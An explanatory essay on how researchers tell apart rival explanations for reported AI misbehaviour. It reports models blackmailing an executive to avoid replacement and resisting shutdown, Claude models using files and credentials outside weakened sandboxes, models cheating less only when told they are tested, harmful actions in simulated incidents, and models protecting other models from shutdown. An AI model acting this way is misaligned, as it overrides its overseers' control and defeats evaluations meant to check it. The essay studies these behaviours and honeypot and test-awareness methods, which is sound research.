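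Self-preservation remains a possible explanation in other experiments. Anthropic found that most of the models it tested would blackmail a company executive to avoid being replaced, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same aims, so an unfinished task does not explain the behaviour. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion that the set-up was unreal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of Palisade's later results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. How common resistance is and what causes it are separate questions, and a model may resist in two tests for different reasons.

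### Why Claude Mythos 5.2 stayed in its sandbox

Anthropic tested its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But the new model's outputs also included suspicions of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. The lower rate may mean that the model behaves better in general, or that it behaves better only when it recognises a test.

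The figures probably come from the evaluation in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which gives a model a routine job and puts something useful just outside the sandbox. The jobs often hint at urgency or ask the model to search for something, but don't give it permission to leave, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. Recent Claude models still reached outside, or tried to, in a fifth to a third of the scenarios. But the rate at which they used that access without reasonable authorisation fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models.

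Anthropic has not fully established why. Its researchers think that training data and exercises about respecting boundaries may have contributed. Clearer instructions helped here too, as describing the sandbox and its rules cut attempts to reach outside it by 68% to 96%. A third possible explanation is therefore that the newer models are better at guessing unstated limits.

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly when it recognises a test and no better than Mythos 5 when it believes the situation is real. It would then have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios as tests to bring 39% down to 3.1%. In Anthropic's general behavioural audit, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, as cheema reports. At that rate, the sandbox figure would have fallen only to about 22%. But a sandbox with a convenient hole in it may be much easier to recognise as a test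 than the average audit conversation, so the calculation doesn't settle whether recognition explains the drop.

The audit figure for test recognition was almost the same for Mythos 5.1 (35%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (36%), yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources about ten times as often as the 5.5 models. A higher rate of recognition can't easily explain that difference, but a change in what a model does after recognising a test could.

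peralice tested this directly on Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. The test added one line to the start of a task on which the model tended to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. In the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% to 53%). So the new model does adjust its conduct when told it is in a test, at least on this task. It also cheated less than its predecessor without the line, which fits better conduct, but fits unprompted recognition equally well. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single tempting task, and a reminder that somebody is measuring behaviour may act as a request to behave.

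Models don't always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 recognised tests much more often than earlier models but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. When Anthropic re-created some cybersecurity incidents in simulation, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. A model may be more willing to take such actions when it believes nothing is real, in which case the sandbox test would overstate the risk.

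A test to distinguish better conduct from test recognition must change what the model believes while keeping the temptation the same. Anthropic could run the same sandbox scenarios while suppressing the internal pattern that represents "this is a test". If the rate stayed at 3.1%, better conduct would be the more likely cause, and if it rose towards 39%, recognition would be. This method depends on the pattern being labelled correctly, and the suppression might have other effects, so the researchers would need to suppress an unrelated pattern for comparison. They could also build scenarios from records of ordinary work, which would give the model less reason for suspicion. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often its model recognises tests but gives little or no estimate of how that recognition changes its behaviour.

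### Whether published reports list the rivals

Reports on what a model did often name several causes. Anthropic did so for the blackmail, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued against self-preservation without ruling it out. Researchers at the University of California found that models act to protect other models from shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), they suggested that the models might be imitating human protectiveness, might be averse to harming any other agent, or might show something like solidarity among AIs. Listing all three is more honest than giving a single answer, but all three fit the reported finding that the behaviour increased when models knew of other models. Researchers can't rule any of them out until they find a situation in which the explanations predict different behaviour, such as one where the agent under threat is a human instead of an AI.

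Reports on a model's inner workings seem less likely to mention rival explanations. According to Méloux and colleagues, researchers in the field tacitly assume that a behaviour has one correct explanation. A paper typically presents one circuit and shows that it passes the tests, but doesn't report how many other circuits would also pass. Researchers can't list all of these for a large model, but they could run the search several times from different starting points and report how much the resulting circuits overlap. A neuron that appears in all of them is a safer finding than one that appears only in the published circuit.
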